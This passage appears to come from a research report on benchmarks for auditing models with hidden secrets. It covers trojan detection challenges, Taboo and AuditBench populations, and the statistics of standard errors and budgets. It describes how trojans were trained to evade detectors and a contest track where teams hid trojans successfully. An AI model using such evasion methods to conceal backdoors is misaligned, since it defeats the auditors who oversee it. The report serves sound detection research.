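| Find the trigger's place and shape | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Final round: detect trojans made to evade detectors | | | | 1,000 |

The first three tasks used equal numbers of networks trained on each of four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The MNIST networks were small, with five layers, while the GTSRB networks were vision transformers, a newer architecture.

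The organizers drew the secrets almost entirely at random. In the first two tasks, half of the trojans use a rectangular patch of randomly black or white pixels as the trigger, and each patch has its own size and position. The other half blend random noise into the whole image. The target label is also random, and the network gives that label to any image with the trigger. In the task of finding the trigger, all the trojans use coloured patches.

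Because the target labels are drawn at random, the chance rate is easy to work out. A guesser who knows only the dataset names the right label one time in 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, one in 43 for GTSRB and one in 100 for CIFAR-100, or about 6% of the time overall.

Mazeika and colleagues made each trojaned network by fine-tuning a clean one. During training, they penalised differences from clean networks and trained the network to ignore incorrect triggers that resembled the real one. Otherwise, a detector might recognise a trojaned network by side effects of the training that have little to do with its trigger. One simple detector adds random patches to images and checks whether the network keeps giving the same label. This works on a carelessly trained trojan because many different patches activate it.

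The precautions made trojans much harder for existing detectors to find. The best of three detectors had an AUROC of 94.1 (out of 100) on digit networks with ordinary trojans, but 73.9 when the trojans were made with a version of the new method.

Fine-tuning can expose a trojan or hide it, depending on whether the investigator has the starting model. TrojAI's evaluators avoided fine-tuning because it made trojans easier to find. Their language models came from a well-known public model, so a detector could subtract the original weights. Fine-tuning made trojans harder to find in the 2022 challenge, which had hundreds of clean networks for each dataset and no obvious one to subtract.

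### Detecting a trojan and describing it

In all, 193 teams joined the challenge and 70 submitted entries. The winners far outperformed the detectors that the organisers had taken from earlier research:

| Task | Measure | Best earlier method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a network has a trojan | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Find the trigger's place and shape | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
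| Final round | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

Overlap is the area the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover together. If both patches are the same size, a score of 28.4% means that about 44% of each patch lies inside the other, and a score of 6.6% means that about 12% does. The winning predictions usually touched the right part of the image but were far from exact. The task didn't require predicting the pattern inside the patch, so even a perfect answer would not have been enough to reproduce the trigger.

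The teams therefore found it far easier to detect that something was hidden than to say what it was. They practically solved the first task but not the second. The ratio of the two scores doesn't show how much easier detection was, because AUROC and overlap are different scales.

The target label is an important exception. The trojan hides it too, but the best team named it almost every time. The difference seems to be the number of possible answers. A label comes from a list of 10 to 100, so a detector can try each one and see which is unusually easy to produce, whereas a patch can have any of a huge number of positions, shapes and patterns. Similarly, in language models, BAIT recovered the response because the response was a fixed string of words that it could build one token at a time.

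The winning detection methods also help explain the gap. The winning team, Exness, calculated statistics for the weights in each layer and used them to train a simple model to tell clean networks from trojaned ones. This worked well for three of the four datasets, even though Mazeika and colleagues had trained the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones. But these statistics don't show where the trigger patch is. To find it, teams had to search for images that make the network misbehave, which is much harder.

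In another part of the competition, teams hid trojans instead of finding them. Each team received 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label, and trained a digit network to match each one. The organisers then tested the networks with three detectors, one of which they had trained on the team's own submission. For the best team, the highest AUROC among the three detectors was 49.3, which is chance level.

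The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the AUROC as low as possible. A detector with an AUROC of 20 is as informative as one with 80, since anyone can reverse its answers. Some teams pushed two of the detectors below 50. Mazeika and colleagues say the winning entries beat the organisers' own trojans even after allowing for this, but scoring teams on how close the AUROC was to 50 would have been better.

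For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit networks with one of the best hiding methods. According to the competition's web page, *Tracks*, teams would get no training networks for this round and were expected to use the methods they had already developed. Three well-known earlier detectors did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 49 to 60, but two teams scored 100. A population on which all existing methods fail may therefore still be easy for new ones.

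### What carries over to models with secrets

Of the methods used in the trojan challenges, training on decoys carries over most directly to models with secrets. If the secret is a trigger phrase, the training data should include similar phrases that do nothing. For a three-word trigger, these could be two of the words, or all three in the wrong order. Otherwise many other phrases may also set off the behaviour. It was fair to require entrants in the 2022 challenge to find the one true patch only because the networks had learned to ignore wrong triggers.

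The "mercury" problem carries over too. A language model fine-tuned on the same phrase thousands of times will probably reproduce it. A builder can check for this by prompting a practice variant with the first word of the phrase. If the model completes the phrase, the benchmark will mostly test whether investigators have thought of this trick.

Storage would be less of an obstacle than in TrojAI's last rounds if each variant were saved as an adapter. Each of the 24 models from April 2024 takes up 12.7 GB because the files contain a full language model. A rank-16 adapter for all the main weight matrices of Gemma 2 9B has about 54 million weights and takes up roughly 0.1 GB. That is about the size of an average image classifier from June 2020, so 1,200 Taboo variants would fit in about the same space as the first image round, plus one copy of Gemma. Training the variants and running the investigators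 would still cost money.

Trojan detectors that learn from labelled examples transfer poorly to identifying secret words. A classifier trained on 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned, has 500 examples of each answer, whereas one trained on 1,000 Taboo models, each with its own word, would have one example of each word and none of any word outside the set. It could probably learn to recognise a model that plays Taboo, which isn't useful, but to name a new word it would have to find some general link between weights and words. The near-perfect detection scores of 2022 are therefore weak evidence that anyone could identify secrets in this way.

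The scores differ for the same reason. AUROC suits a yes-or-no question about a population that is half clean. It can measure how well an investigator distinguishes models with secrets from clean controls, provided the investigator gives a confidence score for each model. If the investigator must name the secret, the score should be the share of correct guesses, as in the target label task.

Trojans also affect a model's replies far less often than Taboo words do. An investigator can chat with a trojaned model for hours without using the trigger and learn nothing, while a Taboo model hints at its word in almost every turn. A method that reads ordinary replies may therefore do well on Taboo and fail completely on a trojan. A population of models with random trigger phrases would better test whether a method can find a secret that the model is not currently using.

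## How many models and how many runs per model

The trojan challenges could train a thousand small networks for one task, but populations of secret-keeping language models usually have fewer than a hundred variants. Scores on these populations therefore depend a good deal on luck, because the builder may draw easy secrets and the investigator may have lucky runs. More runs on the same variants reduce only the second kind of luck.

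### The variance formula

Suppose a builder draws *m* secrets at random, trains one variant for each, and runs an elicitation method *k* times on every variant. Let *p* be the method's true success rate on a given secret, which is the share of successes in an endless series of runs. Across the whole pool, these rates have a mean μ, which the benchmark is meant to estimate, and a variance *B*, the between-secret variance. The variance of the benchmark's score follows in four steps:

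1. A run on a secret with success rate *p* counts as 1 or 0, and this result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pool.
2. Averaging *k* independent runs on a secret divides this part of the variance by *k*, leaving *W*/*k* on average.
3. The observed success rate for one randomly drawn secret therefore has variance *B* + *W*/*k*.
4. Averaging over *m* independently drawn secrets divides everything by *m*.

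The result is

variance of the score = *B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*).

Its square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and μ. With many secrets, the score is within two standard errors of μ about 95% of the time.

A single run on a random secret succeeds with probability μ, so its variance, *B* + *W*, is μ(1 − μ). If μ is 0.5 and the success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, then *B* = 0.09 and *W* = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The table shows four ways to allocate 150 runs in that case. The last column gives the number of runs, each on a fresh secret, that would be equally precise.

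| Secrets | Runs per secret | *B*/*m* | *W*/(*mk*) | Standard error | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 0.0300 | 0.0011 | 0.18 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.0090 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.0030 | 0.0011 | 0.064 | 61 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 | 0.041 | 150 |

The second part of the variance is the same in every row, because it depends only on the total number of runs. The rest of the variance depends on the number of secrets. With three secrets, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 0.17.

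The between-secret standard deviations earlier in this report mostly fell between 10 and 40 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the design with three secrets would have a standard error of 7 points, which is tolerable for some purposes. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be 23 points. A builder who doesn't know the spread should assume a large one, say 30 points. With five runs per secret, the builder would then need 13 secrets for a standard error of 10 points and 49 secrets for 5 points.

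For a fixed number of runs, using a different secret for each run gives the most precision. But each new secret requires training another model, so the cheapest design usually has several runs per secret.

### Getting more from each run

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of question-and-answer benchmarks in the same way, with questions in place of secrets. In one of its examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *B* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6, close to the values in the table. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third there, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

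Miller advises against removing the luck between runs by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a language model always choose its most likely next word. Suppose that at temperature zero the method always succeeds on secrets it used to find more than half the time and always fails on the rest. *W* falls to zero, but *B* rises from 0.09 to 0.25. With 30 secrets, the standard error is then 0.091 however many runs the investigator makes, compared with 0.064 for five ordinary runs per secret. The average success rate can change too. In another of Miller's examples it goes from 67% to 75%, so the benchmark no longer measures the same thing.

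Miller's alternative is to score probabilities instead of sampled answers. If an activation oracle answers with a single word, for example, the referee can record the probability it gives to the secret word. For a fixed prompt, this probability equals the success rate over infinitely many samples, so one calculation replaces all the repeated runs. The method doesn't reduce *B*, and it doesn't work for an agent that reaches its guess through a long conversation.

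### Calculating the standard error from results

A builder can calculate a standard error afterwards without knowing *B* or *W*. If every secret has the same number of runs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the *m* secrets' success rates divided by √*m*. This covers both parts of the formula because random variation between runs already contributes to the spread of the observed rates.

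To estimate *B*, for example when planning a larger benchmark, the builder needs at least two runs per secret. The builder subtracts the average of *r*(1 − *r*)/(*k* − 1) from the variance of the observed rates, where *r* is the observed rate for one secret and *k* is the number of runs per secret. This correction lowered the logit lens's spread on the 20 Taboo words from 23 points to 21.

Runs of the same model share a secret, so it would be a mistake to put all *mk* runs into the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, which treats them as independent. Miller calculated the effect of the equivalent mistake in ordinary benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of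 0.44 points. A clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within a group, was 1.34 points, about three times as large. For RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the clustered standard error was just 10% larger than the unclustered one.

Such errors appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Solomon Messing, which found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does the arithmetic for clustered and paired comparisons of this sort, and says that every method in it is decades old.

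### Fifty years of warnings from psychology

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and tests 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If the analysis accounts only for differences between people, a significant result means that 50 other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs. But these particular nouns may have been easy to read. To draw a conclusion about nouns in general, the researcher has to treat the words as a sample too. In elicitation, the secrets correspond to the words and the runs to the people.

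Clark recommended combining two tests, one that compares the effect with the variation between people (*F*₁) and one that compares it with the variation between words (*F*₂). The combined value, *F*₁*F*₂/(*F*₁ + *F*₂), is always smaller than either, so an effect must be large relative to both kinds of variation to pass.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often each test gives a false positive. In extreme cases, the separate tests did so at least ten times as often as intended, which would turn a 5% rate into at least 50%. Clark's combined test closely matched the more exact test it approximates, but both were too conservative when the words differed little.

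Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny wrote in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), nearly 40 years after Clark's warning, that the problem was still pervasive and largely ignored. Their example was research on attitudes to race, in which participants see photographs of particular Black and white people. Researchers drew conclusions about the two groups but seldom accounted for their choice of photographs.

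Sometimes the investigators are a sample as well. In an earlier auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in one model. This result is weak evidence about how other teams would do, and even weaker evidence about other secrets. If every investigator examines every variant, the variance of the estimate has a third part, the variance between investigators divided by the number of investigators, which adding secrets or runs does not reduce. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) reviews how to analyse such designs and calculate the sample sizes they need.

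### AuditBench's error bar

AuditBench shows how much the choice of formula can matter. With only the default chat tools, the investigator agent succeeded in 35.5% of 896 runs, 64 for each of the 14 behaviours. The usual formula for a proportion, √(0.355 × 0.645/896), gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

If the 14 behaviours stand for a wider class, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 14 success rates divided by √14. A standard deviation of 30 points would make it about 8 points. The true spread is probably larger. Sheshadri and colleagues give exact counts for two behaviours in this setting. The agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17 of 64. If it also found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion in nine runs out of ten, as assumed earlier, the other nine behaviours must average about 12%, and the standard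 deviation is at least 37 points. (The earlier minimum of 28 points did not include the animal-welfare count.)

The standard error is then about 10 points, six times the naive figure. A 95% interval runs from about 14% to 57%, using a multiplier of 2.16 because there are only 14 behaviours. Treating the 56 models as independent would roughly halve the standard error, but this would also be wrong, because four models with the same behaviour are only one draw from the class of behaviours.

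Even the 10-point figure is only a rough guide to other behaviours, because the formula assumes that behaviours are drawn at random, and the team chose these by hand.

### When the secrets are not a sample

It is sometimes right to leave out the between-secret variance. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from different answers to the same question. If only a particular set of questions matters, it is enough to measure prediction noise. Wang's example is a driving test with published questions, which anyone who can answer those questions will pass. An AuditBench user who wants to know whether a bug fix helped on the same 14 behaviours can similarly leave out the variance between behaviours.

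*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) recommends adjusting only if researchers sampled whole groups from a larger set or assigned treatments to whole groups. If they did neither, they should not adjust, even if doing so would change the standard error. In AuditBench every tool was tried on every behaviour, so treatments were not assigned to whole groups. The standard error therefore needs adjusting only if the conclusion is about hidden behaviours in general, rather than these 14.

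For the 14 behaviours alone, the standard error is about 1.1 points or less, because the differences between them no longer count as error. The naive figure of 1.6 points is therefore slightly too large for these behaviours and far too small for any others.

Many cases fall between these two. If the pool has *N* secrets and the builder draws *m* of them without repeats, the first part of the formula, which covers variation between secrets, becomes (*B*/*m*)(1 − *m*/*N*). Drawing 20 words from a list of 1,000 reduces this part by only 2%, while drawing 20 occupations from a list of 30 reduces it by two-thirds. If the builder trains a model for every secret in the pool, this part disappears, since there are no other secrets to generalise to.

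### Comparing two methods

Researchers usually want to know which of two methods is better. They should test both on the same variants and calculate the difference between the two success rates for each secret. The average of these differences is the estimated advantage, and the standard error of that estimate is their standard deviation divided by √*m*. This paired comparison cancels out whatever makes a variant easy or hard for both methods, including random variation in its training.

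Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of secrets needed for a chosen power. With 80% power and a 5% rate of false positives, it becomes

*m* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/δ² ≈ 7.85 × *s*²/δ²,

where δ is the true difference to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The table gives the number of secrets for several values of both.

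| Standard deviation of paired differences | To detect 15 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 32 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 71 | 283 |
| 0.4 | 56 | 126 | 503 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 197 | 785 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many secrets a small benchmark requires, so a builder should add two or three when the result is small. The formula can also be used to find the smallest difference that a benchmark of a given size can reliably detect. If the standard deviation is 0.4, that difference is 25 points with 20 secrets and 30 points with 14. When a benchmark of this size finds no significant difference between two methods, they may still differ substantially.

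The value of *s* depends on how far the methods agree about which secrets are hard. If both have the same *B* and *W*, and their true success rates have a correlation of ρ across secrets, then

*s*² = 2*B*(1 − ρ) + 2*W*/*k*.

With the earlier values of *B* and *W*, five runs per secret and a correlation of 0.5, *s* is 0.39, and detecting a 15-point difference takes 54 secrets. Testing each method on its own random secrets would take 86 per method, or 172 variants in all.

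Repeated runs are more useful here than when measuring one method, because pairing removes part of the variance between secrets but none of the random variance between runs. In the same example, one run per secret would require 144 secrets, 20 runs would require 37, and unlimited runs would require 32.

Wang found an even larger benefit in ordinary benchmarks, after comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the comparison is unpaired and uses one answer per question. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang attributes this to language models being trained on similar data by similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

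This may not carry over to elicitation, because prefilling an answer and reading a model's activations have much less in common than two language models do. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the order of difficulty nearly reversed between the activation oracle and the logit lens. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the number of secrets in the example from 54 to 117. Researchers should estimate *s* from a small pilot with the two methods they want to compare, rather than reuse an estimate from another pair.

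### Two comparisons in AuditBench

The AuditBench agent's success rate was 30.9% when it also had summaries of conversations from Petri and 35.5% when it did not. If all the runs were independent, the 4.6-point difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points and would just reach significance, which would suggest that the summaries do harm.

That conclusion is too strong because the effect of the summaries varied widely between behaviours. With them, the agent's success on deference to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs (38 points), while on animal welfare it fell from 60 to 37 (36 points). Even if the other 12 behaviours all changed by the same amount, the standard error of the paired difference would be 3.9 points, and the 4.6-point loss would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The summaries probably did lower the average on these 14 behaviours, but there is no good evidence that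 they would lower it on others.

The best tool was scaffolded text completion, in which a helper model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text. It reached 58.0%, which is 22.5 points above the default and too large a gain to attribute to luck between runs. As a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the gain is statistically significant only if the paired differences have a standard deviation below about 39 points. That is plausible, but confirming it requires the rate for each behaviour. Benchmark builders should publish those rates as a table of numbers, because other researchers need them for any paired comparison.

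AuditBench also compares 12 tools with the default. If none of them made a difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. A researcher can deal with this by naming the main comparison in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each tool, most simply by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons.

### When there are only a few secrets

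The familiar 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With a handful of secrets, the approximation is poor and the standard error is a rough estimate. The usual remedy is a larger multiplier from Student's *t* distribution, 2.09 for 20 secrets but 4.30 for three. With this correction, the interval in the first row of the table of 150 runs would extend 76 points either side of the score, which rules out almost no possible scores.

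Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated sets of results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. They had set the true success rates themselves, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The 95% intervals based on the bell curve were too narrow, and even with 100 questions they contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly.

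Two alternatives did well with one result per question. One was the Wilson interval, which uses a standard formula and stays between 0% and 100%. The other was a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The table compares the bell-curve interval with Wilson's for a method with one run on each of 20 secrets.

| Secrets found | Bell-curve interval | Wilson interval |
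|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The two intervals agree fairly well in the middle of the range. Near the top, the bell-curve interval includes impossible rates above 100%. After a perfect score it shrinks to a single point, even though 20 successes out of 20 don't prove that the method never fails.

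If the method fails on a share *f* of secrets, the chance of no failures on 20 random ones is (1 − *f*)²⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *f* is 14%, so a perfect score on 20 secrets shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 14%. At the same confidence level, ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 secrets without a failure, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. Ten perfect runs on each of the 20 secrets would not lower the 14% limit, because the method might always fail on certain words that the builder didn't draw.

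The same calculation applies to clean controls. If an investigator raises no false alarms on five controls, its underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. A benchmark with 20 secrets and a few controls may therefore measure the success rate reasonably well but provide very little information about the false-alarm rate.

When each secret has several runs, the Wilson formula no longer applies to the total number of runs. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that jointly estimates the average success rate and the spread between groups worked at every size. It assumes that each group's success rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The model suits a population of secrets well, but with three secrets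 the result will depend heavily on the model's prior assumptions about the spread.

Miller and Bowyer's team give different advice partly because they have benchmarks of different sizes in mind. Miller recommends the central limit theorem and suggests that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer's team also accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Nobody is likely to train 1,000 large language models to keep secrets, so the advice from Bowyer's team is safer for these populations.

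A tiny sample can still be enough to show that success is possible. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because success by luck is very unlikely. Likewise, if an investigator recovers a random ten-word trigger once, with one guess, the method can clearly find such triggers. Estimating how often it does so takes a larger sample.

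### The standard error of an AUROC

AUROC, the usual score for trojan detectors, is an average over all pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. With 60 models of each kind, there are 3,600 pairs but only 120 models, and one clean model with an unusual score affects 60 pairs. The pairs are therefore not independent, much like runs on the same secret.

The usual formula, by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil, allows for this. For an AUROC of *A*, with *n*₁ trojaned and *n*₀ clean models,

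variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₀ − *A*²)]/(*n*₁*n*₀).

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random trojaned models both score higher than one random clean model, and is approximately *A*/(2 − *A*). *Q*₀ is the probability that one random trojaned model scores higher than two random clean ones, approximately 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). For an AUROC of 0.85, the formula gives these results:

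| Models of each kind | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.036 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

Treating the 3,600 pairs in the middle row as independent would give a standard error of 0.006, one-sixth of the correct figure.

The first row matches TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, if its 12 test models were evenly split. Four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 in that round. Under the assumptions behind the approximations for *Q*₁ and *Q*₀, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would get a perfect score on a set this size about 13% of the time. The formula doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it gives a standard error of zero at an AUROC of 1, just as the bell-curve interval does for 20 successes out of 20.

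The formula also assumes that every model is an independent draw. If a population has four models for each behaviour, as AuditBench does, a detector that flags one of them will probably flag the other three. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole behaviours, with all their models, and recalculating the AUROC each time to get a confidence interval. With only 14 behaviours, the interval will probably still be somewhat too narrow.

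## Dividing a fixed budget between models, runs and secrets

Whether to spend money on more variants or on more runs depends on how much a variant costs compared with a run.

### What a variant and a run cost

A builder pays for each variant's training data, training, admission tests and storage, and for the attempts that fail the tests. Each run adds the cost of the investigator's language model and the GPU that serves the target.

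The table estimates the cost of a Taboo-style variant and of a run by an agent like AuditBench's. The number of conversations, the type of GPU and the 25,000 tokens per run come from the published recipes. Everything else, including every price, is an illustrative assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 450 conversations of 700 tokens, at $15 per million tokens | $5 |
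| Training | 2 hours on an H100 GPU at $3 an hour | $6 |
| Admission tests | Hints, ability questions and grading | $5 |
| Storage | 0.1 GB at 2 cents per GB a month | Under 1 cent a month |
| Failed attempts | One attempt in five | $4 |
| Total for an admitted variant | | $20 |
| Investigator's writing | 25,000 tokens at $5 per million | $0.13 |
| Investigator's reading | 50 steps of 25,000 tokens on average, at $1 per million | $1.25 |
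| Serving the target | 12 minutes at $3 an hour | $0.60 |
| Total for a run | | About $2 |

An agent rereads the conversation at every step, so under these assumptions reading costs ten times as much as writing. In the 11,648 runs of Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator wrote roughly 290 million tokens. At $2 per run, those runs would have cost about $23,000, which is more than the cost of the 56 models unless each model cost over $400.

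Other investigators can cost far less or far more. Asking an activation oracle one question costs a small fraction of a cent. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge limited each entry to two days on an A100 GPU for the smaller model and four days for the larger one (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*). At $2 an hour, those limits come to $96 and $192 per entry.

Staff time can cost more than everything else in the budget. The recipe only has to be written once, but if each secret also takes an hour of someone's time at $100 an hour, a variant costs $120 instead of $20.

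### The best number of runs per variant

Let *T* be the cost of a variant, *R* the cost of a run and *C* the total budget. As before, *m* is the number of variants, *k* the number of runs on each, *B* the between-secret variance and *W* the average variance of a single run on a given secret.

1. The design costs *C* = *m*(*T* + *kR*), so the builder can afford *m* = *C*/(*T* + *kR*) variants.
2. The variance of the score is (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*m*.
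3. Substituting for *m* gives (*BT* + *WR* + *kBR* + *WT*/*k*)/*C*.
4. Only *kBR* and *WT*/*k* depend on *k*. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*k* = √(*T*/*R* × *W*/*B*).

The best number of runs per variant does not depend on the budget *C*, so a builder with more money should spend it on training more variants.

The table gives the best *k*, to the nearest whole number, for a method with an average success rate of 50%.

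| Standard deviation between secrets | *B* | *W* | Variant costs 1 run | Variant costs 10 runs | Variant costs 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 0.24 | 5 | 15 | 49 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 40 points | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Nobody knows *B* and *W* exactly before the experiment, but a rough guess is enough. In the middle case, where four runs is best, two runs would raise the variance by 12%, eight would raise it by 9%, and fifty would triple it.

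When a benchmark tests several methods on the same variants, the methods share the cost of training, so the best number of runs per model for each method falls. With *J* methods, *T*/*R* becomes *T*/(*JR*). AuditBench tested 13 tool settings, with 16 runs per model for each. With a standard deviation of 30 points, 16 would be the best number only if training a model cost as much as 1,900 runs. But Sheshadri and colleagues wanted reliable figures for every model, which takes more runs per model than estimating an overall average.

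A paired comparison of two methods needs twice as many runs, but some of the between-secret variance cancels. If the methods' success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across secrets, these effects offset each other and the best *k* is the same as for one method.

If each question to an activation oracle costs a fifth of a cent, a $20 variant costs as much as 10,000 questions, and the best *k* is about 130. At that *k*, random variation between runs adds almost nothing to the error, and only more variants can improve the score much.

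Builders can also spend less of the budget on each run while they develop a method. Sheshadri and colleagues compared versions of their tools by having a model judge whether the output was informative about the hidden behaviour, and ran the full agent only later. They also found that an agent often fails to use good evidence, so such a proxy can't replace the final test.

### A budget of $3,000

Suppose a builder has $3,000 to spend at the prices above. Ten practice variants cost $16 each, or $160 in total, because they don't all have to pass the admission tests. Twenty clean controls with four runs each cost $560. That leaves $2,280 for variants with secrets.

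| Runs per variant | Variants | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 81 | 324 | 4.0 points |
| 16 | 43 | 688 | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 19 | 950 | 7.0 points |

The design with 50 runs per variant uses nearly three times as many runs as the best design, but its standard error is 75% larger.

To compare two methods with the same $3,000, the builder can afford 58 variants with four runs per method. If the methods' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, this is enough to detect a difference of about 15 points with 80% power.

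If each variant cost $120 because a person had to attend to it, $2,280 would buy 16 variants with ten runs each, and the standard error would double to about 8 points. It is therefore worth putting a lot of effort into automating the recipe before trying to save money elsewhere.

### Making variants cheaper

Training cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the most direct way to save money is to use a smaller base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models based on Qwen 3 14B, which has a fifth as many weights as Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models leave room for fewer variants. For example, TrojAI's 12 test models based on Llama 2 7B included only six clean ones, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025).

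Some secrets need a capable model. Cywiński and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B for Taboo and user gender, but chose Llama 3.3 70B for side constraints because the model has to decode Base64. They also picked base models that already had public sparse autoencoders, to avoid the expense of training new ones. Results from a small model that refuses to name a word are also weaker evidence about a frontier model that might work out for itself what to conceal.

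A population can be very large if its models are LoRA adapters on a shared base model. For *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. Each adapter makes the model bring up its own hidden topic, such as basketball, when the user's message starts with a code whose first three digits match a randomly drawn trigger.

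Goel and colleagues then trained one more adapter to make a model name its own hidden topic. They trained it on 4,660 of the models and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were new. With Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 when the researchers just asked the model what it had been trained on. Because the method answers in words, it can name new topics, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels couldn't do.

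A low-budget population can also miss differences in how well a method works. Using low-rank adapters seems to have been a fairly safe way to save resources, but using one recipe for every variant was not. The method still worked on higher-rank adapters. It did worse on Qwen3-4B models in which the researchers had changed all the weights, though it did well on equivalent Gemma models. On a second population, whose secrets were news headlines, it scored 1.25. When the team retrained the method to name the trigger digits instead, it got none right on 100 test adapters for each of five base models.

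Sharing training data saves money too. For example, a builder could generate the ordinary chat in AuditBench's demonstration data once and reuse it for every variant. But an oddity in the shared text could affect the whole population. The variants' errors would then be correlated, and adding more variants would not average them out.

Reusing an old population requires no new training. The builder should use every suitable variant in it, since leaving one out saves only the budget for its runs. The drawbacks are that investigators may already know the secrets, and that an older base model may behave differently from current ones.

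### Sixteen trojans in one image network

Putting several secrets in one model saves even more. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which all entrants studied the same image classifier. It had 16 trojans, and the organisers disclosed 12 of the triggers.

| Trigger | Trojans | How often each trojan worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | 4 disclosed | 92% to 98% |
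| Change of visual style | 4 disclosed | 82% to 100% |
| Object in the photograph | 4 disclosed | 31% to 43% |
| Object in the photograph | 4 undisclosed | 18% to 40% |

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduced an image classifier with trojans that made it mislabel certain images. For example, it could label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The wrong labels were drawn at random from the 1,000 classes the network could recognise, which came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. According to the paper, adding the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

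For the disclosed trojans, entrants had to produce pictures or captions to help other people recognise the trigger. A hundred people chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One entry beat the best earlier method, which had reached 49%.

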